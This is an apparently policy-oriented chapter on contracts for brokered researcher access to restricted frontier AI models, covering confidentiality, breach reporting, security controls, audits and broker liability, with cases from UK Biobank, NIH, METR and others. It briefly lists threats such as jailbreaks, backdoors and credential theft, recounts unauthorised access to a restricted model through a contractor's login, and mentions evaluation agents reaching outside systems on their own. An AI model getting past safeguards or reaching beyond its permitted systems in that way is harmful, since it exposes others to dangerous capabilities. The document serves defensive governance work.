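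A confidentiality clause defines the protected information, limits what the recipient may do with it and lists exclusions. UK Biobank, a British charity, lends health and genetic data from 500,000 volunteers to research institutions under a standard data use agreement, the *Material Transfer Agreement* (2022). The agreement's exclusions are fairly typical. UK Biobank promises to protect written information that an institution has marked as confidential, but not information that the charity already knew, that it lawfully received from someone else without restrictions, or that is public for some reason other than its own breach. It may also disclose information when the law requires it.

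The exclusion for public information makes sense for facts. If a newspaper prints the size of an unreleased model, the researchers who kept the secret should be able to discuss it, but the person who leaked it should remain liable. A rumour is a harder case, because a researcher who confirms it tells the public something new. The clause could still forbid researchers from confirming a rumour until the developer has announced the fact.

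The exclusion for information that is already public would be a mistake for weights, credentials and dangerous outputs. Another copy of working attack code can do more damage even if the first is already online. UK Biobank's clause forbidding institutions to share its data with unauthorised people has no exception for data that someone else has already published.

The requirement to mark information as confidential would also work badly for test material, because an evaluator may send thousands of questions to the model as ordinary prompts and will not mark each one. A model access agreement should make prompts confidential automatically and specify whether the developer's staff may read them or use them for training.

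An onward-sharing clause has to cover services as well as people. A postdoc who pastes a transcript into another company's AI assistant has disclosed it to that company, much as Bryan Pesta disclosed genetic data by uploading it to an unapproved server. UK Biobank lets institutions use outside companies for specific computing tasks, but only under a written contract that binds those companies to equivalent restrictions. The institution is liable for their mistakes as if they were its own.

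### Return or destruction

When a project ends, UK Biobank's agreement requires the institution to destroy the data or make them permanently inaccessible, and to confirm this in writing. The institution may keep its results.

UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) estimates that UK Biobank allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data before it restricted downloads in August 2024, and that about 700 institutions have failed to confirm deletion. Some may have deleted the data and forgotten the form, but UK Biobank cannot tell which. Even a signed confirmation does not prove that the data was deleted. A broker that keeps the model on its own or the developer's servers avoids most of this problem, because the researcher has much less to destroy.

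The agreement should deal separately with material that the researcher derives from the model. The oversight committee considered it reasonably likely that someone could get an AI model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. If so, a university that deleted the records but kept the model would still hold some of the data. Similarly, a researcher who has trained a small model on a restricted model's outputs may have kept some of the restricted model's abilities. The agreement should say whether the small model counts as a result that the researcher can keep.

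A strict destruction clause could also eliminate the evidence that an injured outsider needs. The broker could keep sealed logs for a fixed period after the researcher's copies are destroyed.

### What a reporting clause should require

The HIPAA rules on the limited data sets that hospitals share with researchers offer a short template for a reporting duty. According to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, the recipient must promise to report any use or disclosure "of which it becomes aware" that the data use agreement does not provide for. The duty extends to the recipient's agents, since they accept the same terms.

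The duty covers unpermitted use as well as disclosure, and it does not depend on harm. A model access agreement that adopted it would oblige the university to report the postdoc's unapproved experiment even if nothing had leaked. HIPAA also requires a hospital that knows of a pattern of serious breaches to take reasonable steps to end it and, if those fail, to stop sharing the records and report the problem to the government. An equivalent rule would help when a broker is reluctant to upset a university it often works with.

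However, this template has no deadline, and a recipient that never looks for a breach may never "become aware" of one. UK Biobank requires institutions to report a security incident, or a reasonably suspected near miss, within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, even if their information is incomplete. NIH's agreement for genetic data also gives institutions 24 hours to report a data breach.

Reporting within 24 hours is probably quick enough for a leaked launch date, but it is too slow for a stolen key to a model that can break into computers. In that case, the clause should require an immediate telephone call followed by a written report.

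A chain of contracts makes the delay worse. Suppose the postdoc notices a leak at 9 a.m. on Monday. If the university has 24 hours to tell the broker, and the broker has 24 hours to tell the developer, the developer may not hear until 9 a.m. on Wednesday. It could take longer still if the university's time starts only when the postdoc tells its security office. A clause for the invented case might say:

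> The University shall report to the Broker and the Developer, at the same time, any actual or reasonably suspected use or disclosure of Protected Material that this Agreement does not permit. It shall do so within 24 hours after any member of the project team becomes aware of it, even if its information is incomplete.

The phrase "any member of the project team" gives the university a reason to train its staff, but it also puts the university in breach if a student hides a mistake. The university may ask for an exception for such cases. It would be sensible for the developer to agree, provided the university reports promptly once it finds out, because without the exception the university would also have a reason to hide the mistake.

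If a model access agreement adopts UK Biobank's rule on publicity, it should add an exception for urgent warnings to people at risk. Under that rule, an institution may not announce an incident or report it to a regulator without UK Biobank's written consent, unless the law requires the disclosure. Without the exception, a university might have to ask permission before warning a company that someone had leaked code for attacking its software.

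### Restricted access through a contractor's account

Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group in a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. They used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026) identifies the forum as a private Discord chat. The contractor worked directly with Anthropic, but a broker that issues accounts to researchers would face the same risk.

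The group gained access through the contractor's environment, and Anthropic found no indication that the activity had spread beyond it. The public learned of the access from Bloomberg, whose source showed it screenshots and a live demonstration. It is unclear whether Anthropic or the contractor had noticed the access earlier, although the group had been using the model regularly. Anthropic later reported that it had revoked the access, according to CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre.

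Revoking the account ended the group's access to the model because the group had not taken the weights. Bloomberg's source said that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. A more malicious group could have collected attack code while it had access, and revocation would not have recovered it.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the contractor's terms or said who paid for the investigation. Under a clause like UK Biobank's, which makes an institution liable for the acts of its people, the contractor would probably have been liable for what its worker did. The 24-hour rule might not have helped, because the person whose credentials the group was using may have been the only one at the contractor who knew.

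### UK Biobank data in public places

Researchers with access to UK Biobank's data have exposed it both carelessly and deliberately. Careless exposure usually happens when researchers post their analysis code online, as journals commonly require, and include some of the data by mistake. UK Biobank first found participants' data in a public code repository in 2022 and had the researcher remove it. It has since built automated tools to search for more, but in March 2026 The Guardian reported dozens of exposures, one of them covering hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. The data did not include names, but anyone could have copied the data before it was removed.

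UK Biobank learned of the deliberate exposure on 14 April 2026, when an anonymous researcher emailed to say that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank found three listings that appeared to offer records about individual participants. It had not detected them itself, even though it was already paying a company to search the internet and dark web. Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

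The senior researcher responsible for the project at Second Xiangya Hospital told UK Biobank that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export data. The researcher's counterpart at Tongji Hospital reported that a temporary employee had done much the same. UK Biobank had little opportunity to check these accounts independently.

UK Biobank's 2022 agreement forbids this kind of sharing and makes the institution responsible for its researchers. The hospitals may have signed a later version. Under the 2022 wording, a hospital might argue that an unregistered postgraduate was not one of its "Applicant Researchers". UK Biobank could reply that the hospital had failed to keep the data secure. That argument would matter to UK Biobank because the agreement normally limits an institution's liability to the access fees but removes the limit when the institution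 causes a security incident.

The published report does not record a payment by any hospital. UK Biobank banned the institutions it had linked to the listings and told several of them to delete data or close projects. It also closed its research platform to everyone and informed 28,582 researchers, covering their storage charges and the cost of analyses that the closure had interrupted. Researchers complained that thesis deadlines and funding milestones were at risk. UK Biobank also wrote to about 425,000 participants, and by 22 May, 158 participants had confirmed they wanted to withdraw.

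Reporting within UK Biobank was slow too. Staff opened an incident within an hour of the email, but the full board did not hear about it for a week. Participants learned of it from a ministerial statement two days after that, and many heard from the news before UK Biobank wrote to them. The oversight committee now wants such incidents to reach a board committee within 24 hours. A model broker needs a similar internal deadline, because the university's prompt report may otherwise be delayed inside the broker.

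### Information that a developer's employee shares

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team around the beginning of October 2026. The dispute over their dismissal shows how hard it can be to tell a leak from an authorised disclosure. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's inquiry into it. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

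OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information and breaking its policies. It did not give specific reasons or publicly link the dismissals to METR. Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

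In a joint letter on 8 October, the three dismissed researchers denied any wrongdoing in their communication with METR and denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the news outlet The Information. The letter says that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI responded that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". An outsider cannot tell who is right without seeing the policies and messages involved.

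METR had a direct arrangement with OpenAI, but the same dispute could arise with a broker between them. The agreement should name the employees who may give information to the broker or the researcher, and specify which subjects need someone else's approval. A researcher who receives information from a named employee should be able to rely on that employee's authority. If the developer later decides that the employee shared too much, it can ask for the material back, but it should not be able to accuse the researcher of a leak.

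### Tracing a leak

UK Biobank traced the three listings by matching the data with participant identifiers it had issued to particular projects. For two of them, a screenshot was enough. In one of these cases, the identifiers in the screenshot came from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset that the hospital's lead researcher obtained from the seller came from a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital and three other institutions. UK Biobank banned Beijing Chao-Yang and one of its collaborators while the investigation was open, and said it might reconsider. It could not conclusively link another dataset, from a later tip-off, to any project.

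Tracing a leak to a project may not identify who is liable. Each institution signs its own agreement with UK Biobank and is not responsible for its collaborators, so the four institutions on the Shanghai project could each blame the others. A broker should mark each institution's copy separately, and preferably each person's. This is possible for credentials and, with more effort, for documents and weights, but not for facts, because giving each university a slightly different description of the model would spoil the research.

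Even a good mark identifies only the copy that leaked, and whoever leaked it may have stolen it. The contract can therefore make each university liable for leaks from its own copy and accounts, unless it proves that someone else was at fault.

Some leaks will remain untraceable. Suppose forty universities hold the same unmarked document and somebody publishes it. If nothing distinguishes the universities, the chance that any particular one was the source is at most 1 in 40, and lower still if the document might have come from the broker or the developer's own staff. A civil court normally requires the developer to show that its allegation is more likely than not to be true.

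Courts occasionally relax this requirement. In 1980 a woman who said the drug DES had injured her could not tell which manufacturer had made the pills her mother took, but the California Supreme Court allowed her to sue several of them. Each manufacturer's liability would depend on its market share. But all of them had sold the drug, whereas thirty-nine of the forty universities may have done nothing wrong.

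The universities could agree by contract to share the loss equally, with each paying $1 million of the $40 million. But each would then have less reason to spend on security. Suppose a precaution costs $300,000 a year and removes a 2 per cent annual chance of a leak. It saves the group an average of $800,000 a year, so it is worth buying, but the university that pays for it saves only $20,000 a year of its own money. Careful universities would also have good reason not to join, because they would be insuring institutions they cannot supervise.

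The broker is better placed to make leaks traceable, since it can mark the copies and keep the access logs. It should bear some of the loss if it promised to do these things and did not. Making it pay for every untraceable leak would be harsher, and the broker in the hypothetical case has only $13 million.

By default, the developer should probably bear the loss from an untraceable leak if the broker has done what it promised. The developer knows what the secret is worth, can decide how many people receive it and may have leaked it itself. It will object that this gives universities less reason to be careful. The objection is fair if most leaks are untraceable, but much weaker if the broker marks every copy it can so that leaks can be traced.

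Other researchers may lose access while the broker investigates a leak, whatever the contract's financial terms. UK Biobank's suspension affected researchers at institutions with no connection to the listings. A brokered agreement should state when the broker may suspend everyone, how soon it must review the decision, and whether projects not involved in the leak get their lost time back.

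## Security duties and the right to audit them

Suppose the developer's secrets leaked because a thief used a fake login page to capture the postdoc's password. Whether the university has to pay for the loss depends largely on how its contract words the duty to keep the account secure, and also on whether anyone can inspect the records of what the university did.

### Three ways to word the duty

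The contract could list *named controls*. If the university promised to protect every account with a hardware security key (a small device the user must touch to log in), the claimant must prove that the postdoc's account did not require one, which login records will usually settle, and that the missing key caused the loss. Causation is easy to prove if the thief used a stolen password but hard if nobody knows how the thief got in. But lists go out of date, and a university that applied every listed control has kept its promise even if it ignored an obvious danger that the list omits.

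The university could instead promise to meet an *external standard*, such as NIST SP 800-171, a US government catalogue of security requirements for organisations that hold sensitive federal information. The claimant then has to show which requirement the university failed to meet on the day of the theft. That usually takes an expert assessor, and the parties may disagree about which machines the standard covered. If the postdoc logged in from a personal laptop, the university will say the laptop was outside the system it promised to protect.

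Under a duty to take *reasonable care*, the claimant must prove what a competent university would have done and that the defendant did less. Common practice is useful evidence, but following it is not a complete defence. In 1932 a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for sending out tugs without working radios, although most owners did not supply them. Brokered model access has no common practice yet, so a court would have to borrow one from data security or from direct evaluations. This duty has the advantage of covering dangers that nobody thought to list.

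A sensible contract would probably combine a short list of controls required from the first day, a standard for everything else, and a duty of reasonable care for anything the list and the standard miss. It should specify whether meeting the standard is enough to prove reasonable care, because the university will argue that it is.

### RUSI's controls and who applies them

The RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues is the most detailed published starting point for a list of named controls. They consulted 39 experts, either in three online workshops between October and December 2025 or individually. Google paid for the project, and RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* lists staff from Google, Google DeepMind, METR and Irregular among the members. The report therefore reflects what developers and established evaluators worry about. Its severity ratings are expert judgements, which the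 report calls indicative, and many of its examples come from incidents that did not involve evaluators.

The report describes seven risks:

- *Model theft* covers copying the weights and training an imitation on the model's outputs.
- *Capability reconstruction* means learning enough about how the developer built the model to make a similar one.
- *Model manipulation* is a lasting change to the model itself, such as a hidden backdoor.
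- A *jailbreak* gets past the model's safeguards without changing the model.
- *Accidental exposure* is an unintended disclosure through human or technical error.
- *Credential compromise* happens when an attacker obtains someone's login.
- *Access persistence* means that access continues after it should have ended.

The report treats weaponisation, meaning use of the model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of these risks. It gives the highest overall rating to permission to alter the model's internals and one of the lowest to permission to query the model, though Hurel and colleagues warn that attackers can use even low-rated access to get a foothold.

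For most of these risks, the report recommends technical, procedural and contractual controls. For credential compromise, for example, it recommends hardware keys, security training, monitoring for unusual activity, and a contract that requires an assessment of the evaluator's security before access begins. For access persistence, it recommends credentials that expire automatically, a checklist for closing accounts, and a contractual end date. The table of controls has no row for model manipulation, despite the high rating for write access. The jailbreaks row includes isolated environments for fine-tuning, but a broker that lets researchers fine-tune a model would need further controls, such as a check that nobody else ever uses the altered copy.

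Hurel and colleagues assign every technical control to the developer, and every contractual control and almost all procedural controls to the developer and evaluator jointly. This division suits an evaluator who logs in to the developer's systems. But the framework gives an intermediary no role, and a broker that hosts the research would itself manage the logins, isolated environments and expiry dates.

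"Joint" is a risky word to copy into a contract. If a former student's account is still open, the developer and the university have both failed to close it, and each can blame the other. Anthropic and Irregular had a similar problem with the internet connection that both could have checked. A brokered agreement should make one party responsible for each security control and, where possible, have a different party check it. For example, the university could tell the broker when somebody leaves, the broker could close the account within a day, and the developer could review a monthly list of open accounts.

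The report also recommends both session logging and a strict ban on "distillation-style" data logging, meaning the collection of outputs that could train an imitation model. The parties need to reconcile the two, because a complete set of transcripts could serve as evidence after a breach or as training data for such a model. The contract should therefore specify who keeps the transcripts, and the broker is the obvious choice.

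### What METR does

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) shows how an organisation that already handles unreleased models applies these controls. METR works directly with developers, without a broker.

METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". Only the researchers directly involved in an evaluation are allowed to know which developer's unreleased model they are testing. They give each model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and use it even when everyone in the conversation knows the real name. The levels appear as labels on documents and chat channels. Software prevents staff from sharing a document outside METR unless they have explicitly marked it for sharing.

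Some of the rules address leaks that a contract drafter might not think of. METR warns its staff that if they confirm they do not have access to one model, people can draw conclusions when they decline to answer about another. Calendar event titles can appear on the screens outside meeting rooms. METR also cautions staff about forecasting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge of the subject. New employees practise answering awkward questions in a mock interview.

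METR accepts only FIDO2 logins, which use a cryptographic key tied to the genuine website. This would probably have stopped the thief in the example, because a fake page cannot reuse the key's response. Most services also reject devices that METR has not approved, which makes it harder for an employee to lend an account to friends. Only people authorised to work with a model can read its transcripts. METR sends most of its logs to a central system that looks for signs of compromised accounts, and automatically escalates any alert that staff have not resolved within 12 hours. METR carries out security tests and audits at least once a year.

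A broker could turn most of this into named controls, but it should write them into the contract instead of referring to METR's web page, which METR can change. It should also apply them only to the devices and accounts that a project uses. METR can decide what software runs on every computer it owns, but a university with thousands of academics, many of whom write their own software, would find that very difficult.

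### What a SOC 2 report shows

METR also has what it calls a SOC 2 Type I certification. SOC 2 is a report format from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on an organisation's controls. A *Type I* report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date, and a *Type II* report also covers whether they worked over a period. For instance, minware's *SOC 2 Type II Report* (2025), on a software company, covers the year to 30 September 2025.

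METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers one platform, which METR uses to run evaluations, as of 1 August 2025. The auditor assessed whether the design of the platform's controls gave reasonable assurance that METR would meet its own service commitments and system requirements. The audit applied the criteria for security but not those for confidentiality, privacy, availability or processing integrity. The report is useful evidence that an outsider has examined METR's system and found a credible set of controls.

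The report cannot show that staff followed those controls on 2 August, or that the controls are strong enough for a particular developer's model. An opinion on one platform also does not cover a conversation in a restaurant. If a breach happened in December 2026, a 16-month-old report on the design of the controls would help METR show that it had taken security seriously, but the claimant would ask for the logs from the day of the breach. A contract that requires "SOC 2" should therefore specify the type, the system, the criteria and the maximum age of the report. Twelve months would be a reasonable maximum. According to a notice in Iterative's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2024), an organisation must stop using the SOC logo unless it gets a new report within that time.

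### NIH's standard for controlled-access data

NIH applies a single standard to thousands of research projects. Since 25 January 2025, people who use its controlled-access human genetic data have had to protect it to the NIST SP 800-171 standard. NIH (2024) allows users outside the United States who cannot meet that standard to use the international standards ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 instead. Any outside cloud service a researcher uses must comply too. NIH was still teaching universities about the standard in April 2026, at its *2026 Extramural Community Days* (2026).

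The standard covers areas such as access control, encryption, monitoring and incident response. CASC's *NIST SP 800-171* (2025), a guide from an association of university computing centres, explains that the second revision has 110 controls and requires an assessor to check 320 separate points. The third has 97 controls but 390 points. NIH asks for the third revision and accepts the second, while the US Defense Department requires the second. A university that works for both may therefore have to document its security twice.

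Universities do not have to meet every requirement before they get the data. NIH refused to delay the start date but agreed to accept gaps if the institution had done its best and had a written plan to reduce the remaining risk, according to *Summary of Recent Significant Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025) by COGR, an association of research universities. The form for data from the ABCD Study (2025), a study of adolescent development, states that institutions with such plans "will be considered compliant".

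This rule is fair to a university with an old computer system, but it changes what a claimant has to prove. Suppose the university has no second login check in March and plans to install one in June. If a thief uses the postdoc's password in April, the university can say that it met the standard because it had a plan. A model access agreement should therefore name the few controls that must be in place from the start. It could give the university more time to finish its written procedures, but not to protect the login.

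NIH relies mainly on what researchers and their institutions tell it. On the ABCD form, the lead researcher ticks a box to attest that the data will be secure, although a psychologist in that role is unlikely to know how the university configures its servers. Both the researcher and the institution could face compliance action for misleading statements, according to the University of Kentucky's *Extracted Questions and Answers from NIH Security Best Practices* (2025). The Defense Department is stricter and requires contractors to report a compliance score. An inaccurate score can lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act. CASC expected the department to begin requiring outside audits for some contracts in 2026.

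When NIH (2025) proposed a wider data policy in December 2025, it acknowledged that the US Government Accountability Office had recommended that it monitor researchers' compliance proactively and comprehensively. A broker that used NIH's attestation without adding inspections would be copying the part that government auditors wanted to strengthen.

NIH holds the repositories that store and share the data to a different standard, the Moderate level of NIST SP 800-53 (NIH, 2024). These repositories are the closest equivalent to a broker. A thief who breaks into one may reach many datasets at once, so it makes sense to require more of it than of one laboratory. Under NIH (2025), whose security requirements took effect on 25 February 2026, a repository that cannot comply may move its data to one that can. A model broker should have a similar arrangement, so that its researchers do not all lose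 access if it cannot maintain its security.

### The Five Safes and official statistics

Statistical offices often keep data in a secure environment and have researchers work there. In the United Kingdom, the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the UK Statistics Authority accredit researchers, their projects and the environments where they work. Researchers can analyse records in these environments but cannot normally download them, and trained staff check the results before releasing them.

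The usual way to plan such access is the *Five Safes*, a framework that originated at the Office for National Statistics in the early 2000s. It consists of five questions, which a broker could adapt:

| | Official statistics | Access to a restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | Is the experiment worth its risks, and does the protocol control them? |
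| Safe people | Can we trust the researchers to follow the rules? | Can they also run dangerous tests competently? |
| Safe settings | Does the environment prevent unauthorised use? | Does it restrain the model as well as the researcher? |
| Safe data | How easily could someone identify a person in the records? | Would a less capable version of the model answer the question? |
| Safe outputs | Do the results reveal confidential information? | Do they reveal secrets or usable attack code? |

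A statistical office weighs the questions together, so it can allow a less restrictive setting when the records contain no names and insist on a locked room when they are very sensitive. A model broker could do the same, for example by letting a postdoc use the public version of a model from home but not the version that never refuses.

The setting needs the biggest change because records in a secure room are passive, whereas the agents in the 2026 cyber evaluations reached outside systems by themselves. A broker should block outgoing connections by default and open only those that the protocol needs.

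NIH's approach is cheaper for the data holder, because each university supplies its own computers and staff. The statistical approach gives the holder much better evidence. If records leak from a university's server, NIH has to ask the university what happened, but the operator of a secure environment can look at its own logs.

### Where the researcher does the work

The university has most of the security duties on the researcher's own systems, and it holds most of the evidence of whether it meets them. This may be acceptable when the postdoc only sends queries to a model on the developer's servers. It is a poor arrangement when the model's weights are stored on the university's side, because a single copied file can make every other precaution useless.

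A *broker's secure environment* reduces the university's duties to things it can reasonably control, such as who has an account and which device they use. The broker takes on the rest, and a fault in its systems can affect every project. CASC reports that some universities already share the cost of a secure computing environment by subscribing to another institution's instead of building their own. Those that build their own should expect to spend at least a year on it. Renting from a cloud company is quicker, but according to several studies cited by CASC, high-performance computing costs three to eight times as much in the cloud as on site. This difference matters for a broker because large models need expensive processors.

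When a researcher works at *the developer's premises*, the developer controls the building, the machines and the logs, so a university would have a strong argument that it should not pay for a theft through the developer's network. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing some sensitive information to a few members of an audit team on site, under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. The proposal is for audits of developers, but the method could also suit a researcher who needs to examine weights. However, the researcher has to travel, needs the developer's permission to enter, and may have to run confidential tests on machines that the developer can watch.

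The last problem is common. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* concludes that current methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly. Moving the work to the broker helps only if both sides trust the broker with their secrets.

### Hiding the model and the test from each other

A *secure enclave* could reduce the need for that trust. It is a protected area of a computer that encrypts the data it is processing, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. Through a process called attestation, it also produces a signed record of the software it is running, which outsiders can verify.

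OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (now AISI) and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the procedure. Each side put its confidential material on its own server, along with a fabricated version that the other side could see. A researcher used the fabricated versions to write the test code. Both organisations then reviewed the code and the rules for releasing results, and either could refuse. After both approved, their servers sent the real material through an encrypted channel to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

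The trial's "real" material was public. GPT-2, a model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The trial therefore showed that two organisations could agree on a test and run it this way, but not that the enclave could withstand a determined attempt to steal something valuable.

Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call, including 71 seconds to move the files and run it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that running the evaluation took "under two hours", and neither account explains the difference. Either time would be tolerable for a single test but a nuisance for a postdoc who changes the code ten times a day, because both sides have to approve each version.

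The trial had other limits. Anthropic could read the institute's test code, though not its questions, and the researcher could see the model's structure. Trask and colleagues also warn that when a model is too large for one machine, the timing of messages between processors could leak information.

OpenMined repeated the exercise in August 2026, this time with confidential material. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, two evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a non-profit auditing institute, used unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind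 AI evaluations* that Google had previously protected outside prompts with zero-logging rules and contracts.

This is much better evidence than the 2024 trial, although the published accounts come mainly from the participants. Even Beers and Toner work at a Georgetown University centre that OpenMined thanks for early funding and support. Flash-Lite is also a small model, and the enclave ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the encryption to keep Google out. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (2026), explains that an enclave does not hide each side's material from the other "out of the box", so the parties need an additional procedure.

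The contract has to make the code review procedure binding. It should say who reviews the code and who bears the loss if both reviewers miss a line that prints part of the model's weights in the results. If the test ran in a secure enclave, the broker could host it without seeing either side's secrets. The attestation record would also show exactly what code had run, and after a leak that would be far more convincing evidence than testimony from two sets of witnesses.

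But the same secrecy makes misuse harder to detect. If the developer cannot see the postdoc's prompts, it cannot notice that the work has moved from the approved test system to a real hospital. The enclave suits a fixed list of questions much better than open-ended work with a model that can use tools. In the invented case, the broker would need to see enough to monitor the experiment, or the protocol would have to cut off all outside connections.

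NIST has agreed to work with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the research to inform voluntary standards. Drafters could cite a published standard. Until then, a contract that requires only "a secure enclave" leaves most of the security duty undefined.

### Who may inspect whom

An *audit right* is a contractual right to inspect another party's compliance, or to have a third party do so. Without one, the broker may not learn that a security control was missing until a thief has exploited the gap. Hurel and colleagues' contractual controls include a security assessment before access begins, but no right to inspect the evaluator's systems afterwards.

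In a chain of contracts, the developer can ordinarily inspect only the broker. It needs the broker to obtain a matching right against each university and to pass on the findings. The developer may prefer to send its own staff, but they could see unpublished research or another developer's confidential model. An independent assessor would be safer. For the invented case, the clause might say:

> The Broker may appoint an independent assessor to inspect the Project Systems once in any twelve months, and again after any Security Incident. The Broker shall pay for each inspection, but the University shall reimburse the cost if the assessor finds that a control in Schedule 2 was missing.

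Limiting the inspection to "Project Systems" keeps the assessor away from student records. The reimbursement rule gives the university a reason to maintain its controls and the broker a reason not to order needless inspections. A small university should ask for a cap on what it can owe under this clause, since one forgotten setting could otherwise lead to a six-figure bill.

Developers should be subject to inspection too. A university that gives a developer its test questions may rely on a promise that nobody will log them. An assessor could check the settings on the developer's servers and tell the university whether the promise is being kept, without revealing anything else. The broker, which may hold both sides' secrets, should expect inspections on behalf of both.

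METR tests and audits its own security at least once a year, while the Defense Department's scheme, according to CASC, requires a new outside certification only every three years. Three years is too long for model access, because a one-year project could begin and end between two inspections. Brundage and colleagues point out that findings about an AI developer can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend extra reviews after major changes. A university that replaces its login system should likewise expect a new check of that system only.

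One audit can satisfy several developers if they agree in advance on the standard, the systems it covers and the assessor's qualifications. A company can already show the same SOC 2 report to all its customers. The UK Statistics Authority's accreditation similarly gives different data owners a common basis for trusting an environment, though each can still refuse to share its data. The contracts should allow every developer to rely on the report, because an assessor hired by one of them may otherwise have no legal obligation to the others. Any mistake by the assessor would also affect all the developers.

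Moving the research into the broker's environment could save a lot of money by replacing most of the universities' separate assessments with one. CASC quotes a federal estimate of $117,768 for an outside assessment of a larger institution, covering three years. At that rate, assessing forty universities would cost about $4.7 million, or about $18.8 million if four developers each insisted on their own assessments. The savings could be large even if the single assessment cost several times the federal estimate.

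### Demanding the developer's own level of security

A developer has a good argument for asking everyone with access to match its own security. Stolen weights are equally dangerous whether they came from the developer or from a university with a small IT department, and a thief has reason to try the university first. A developer that spends heavily on protecting a model therefore gains little if it gives a copy to somebody who cannot protect it. The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview began with a contractor's credentials.

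The objection is that only rich institutions could comply. CASC collects some figures for NIST SP 800-171, which is probably well below what a leading developer would want for its weights:

| | Smaller institutions | Larger institutions |
|---|---|---|
| IT costs | $12,500 | about $147,000 |
| Preparation and training | $7,400 | $65,555 |
| Self-assessment, for three years | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Outside assessment, for three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |

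The IT and training figures come from a survey of COGR's members, in which smaller institutions were those spending less than $100 million a year on research. The assessment figures are federal estimates. None of these figures includes new high-performance computers. CASC thinks a fully isolated system could cost millions of dollars a year to run.

The smaller institutions in the survey spent less than a tenth as much as the larger ones on IT and training, perhaps because they had fewer systems to protect. But an outside assessment would cost them 89 per cent of what it would cost the larger ones. A requirement for outside audits would therefore be hardest on the institutions a broker is supposed to help. It could also give a developer a respectable reason to turn away researchers it doesn't want.

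"The developer's own level" of security is a bad contractual standard. Developers do not publish all their security measures, so a university could not tell whether it had complied. The standard would also rise whenever the developer bought new security tools. The developer should specify in the agreement which measures it requires.

The fairest solution is to match a university's security duties to what it holds. A university whose researchers only send queries from approved devices could start with hardware keys, prompt closure of old accounts and an annual check. One that stores model weights should meet something close to the developer's standard. If it can't afford to, its researchers should work in the broker's environment or at the developer's premises. This would keep small institutions in the programme without lowering protection for the most valuable material.

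It would also move much of the cost to the broker. An isolated environment that cost $2 million a year would use up the hypothetical broker's $3 million of reserves in 18 months, so developers or funders would have to pay for it.

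## What the broker itself answers for

A broker that hosts research has to keep its own systems secure. Whether it also has to pay for losses that researchers cause depends on what it has promised the developer about them. Suppose the postdoc in the invented case sells the developer's secrets to a competitor, which costs the developer $40 million. The postdoc can't pay, so the developer will try to recover the money from the university and from the broker that gave the postdoc access.

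### Conduit, gatekeeper and guarantor

A *conduit* passes applications to the developer and promises nothing about the applicants. To hold it liable, the developer would have to prove that it passed them on badly, for instance by losing the page on which the postdoc admitted to a previous ban.

A conduit can take on more responsibility by vouching for an applicant. If the broker adds a note calling the postdoc "a careful researcher with an excellent record", the developer may rely on it. English law can make someone liable for a careless statement even without a contract. The leading case is *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), in which an advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's favourable reference for one of the agency's clients. The bank won because it had given the reference "without responsibility". A broker that wants to remain a conduit should attach similar words to anything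 it writes about an applicant.

A *gatekeeper* promises to take reasonable care in vetting researchers, monitoring their work and revoking their access. As with any duty of reasonable care, the developer has to prove that the broker took less care than a competent broker would have, and that this failure caused the loss. Causation is often harder to prove. A broker that skipped a reference check is liable for the resulting loss only if the referee would have revealed something bad enough to keep the researcher out.

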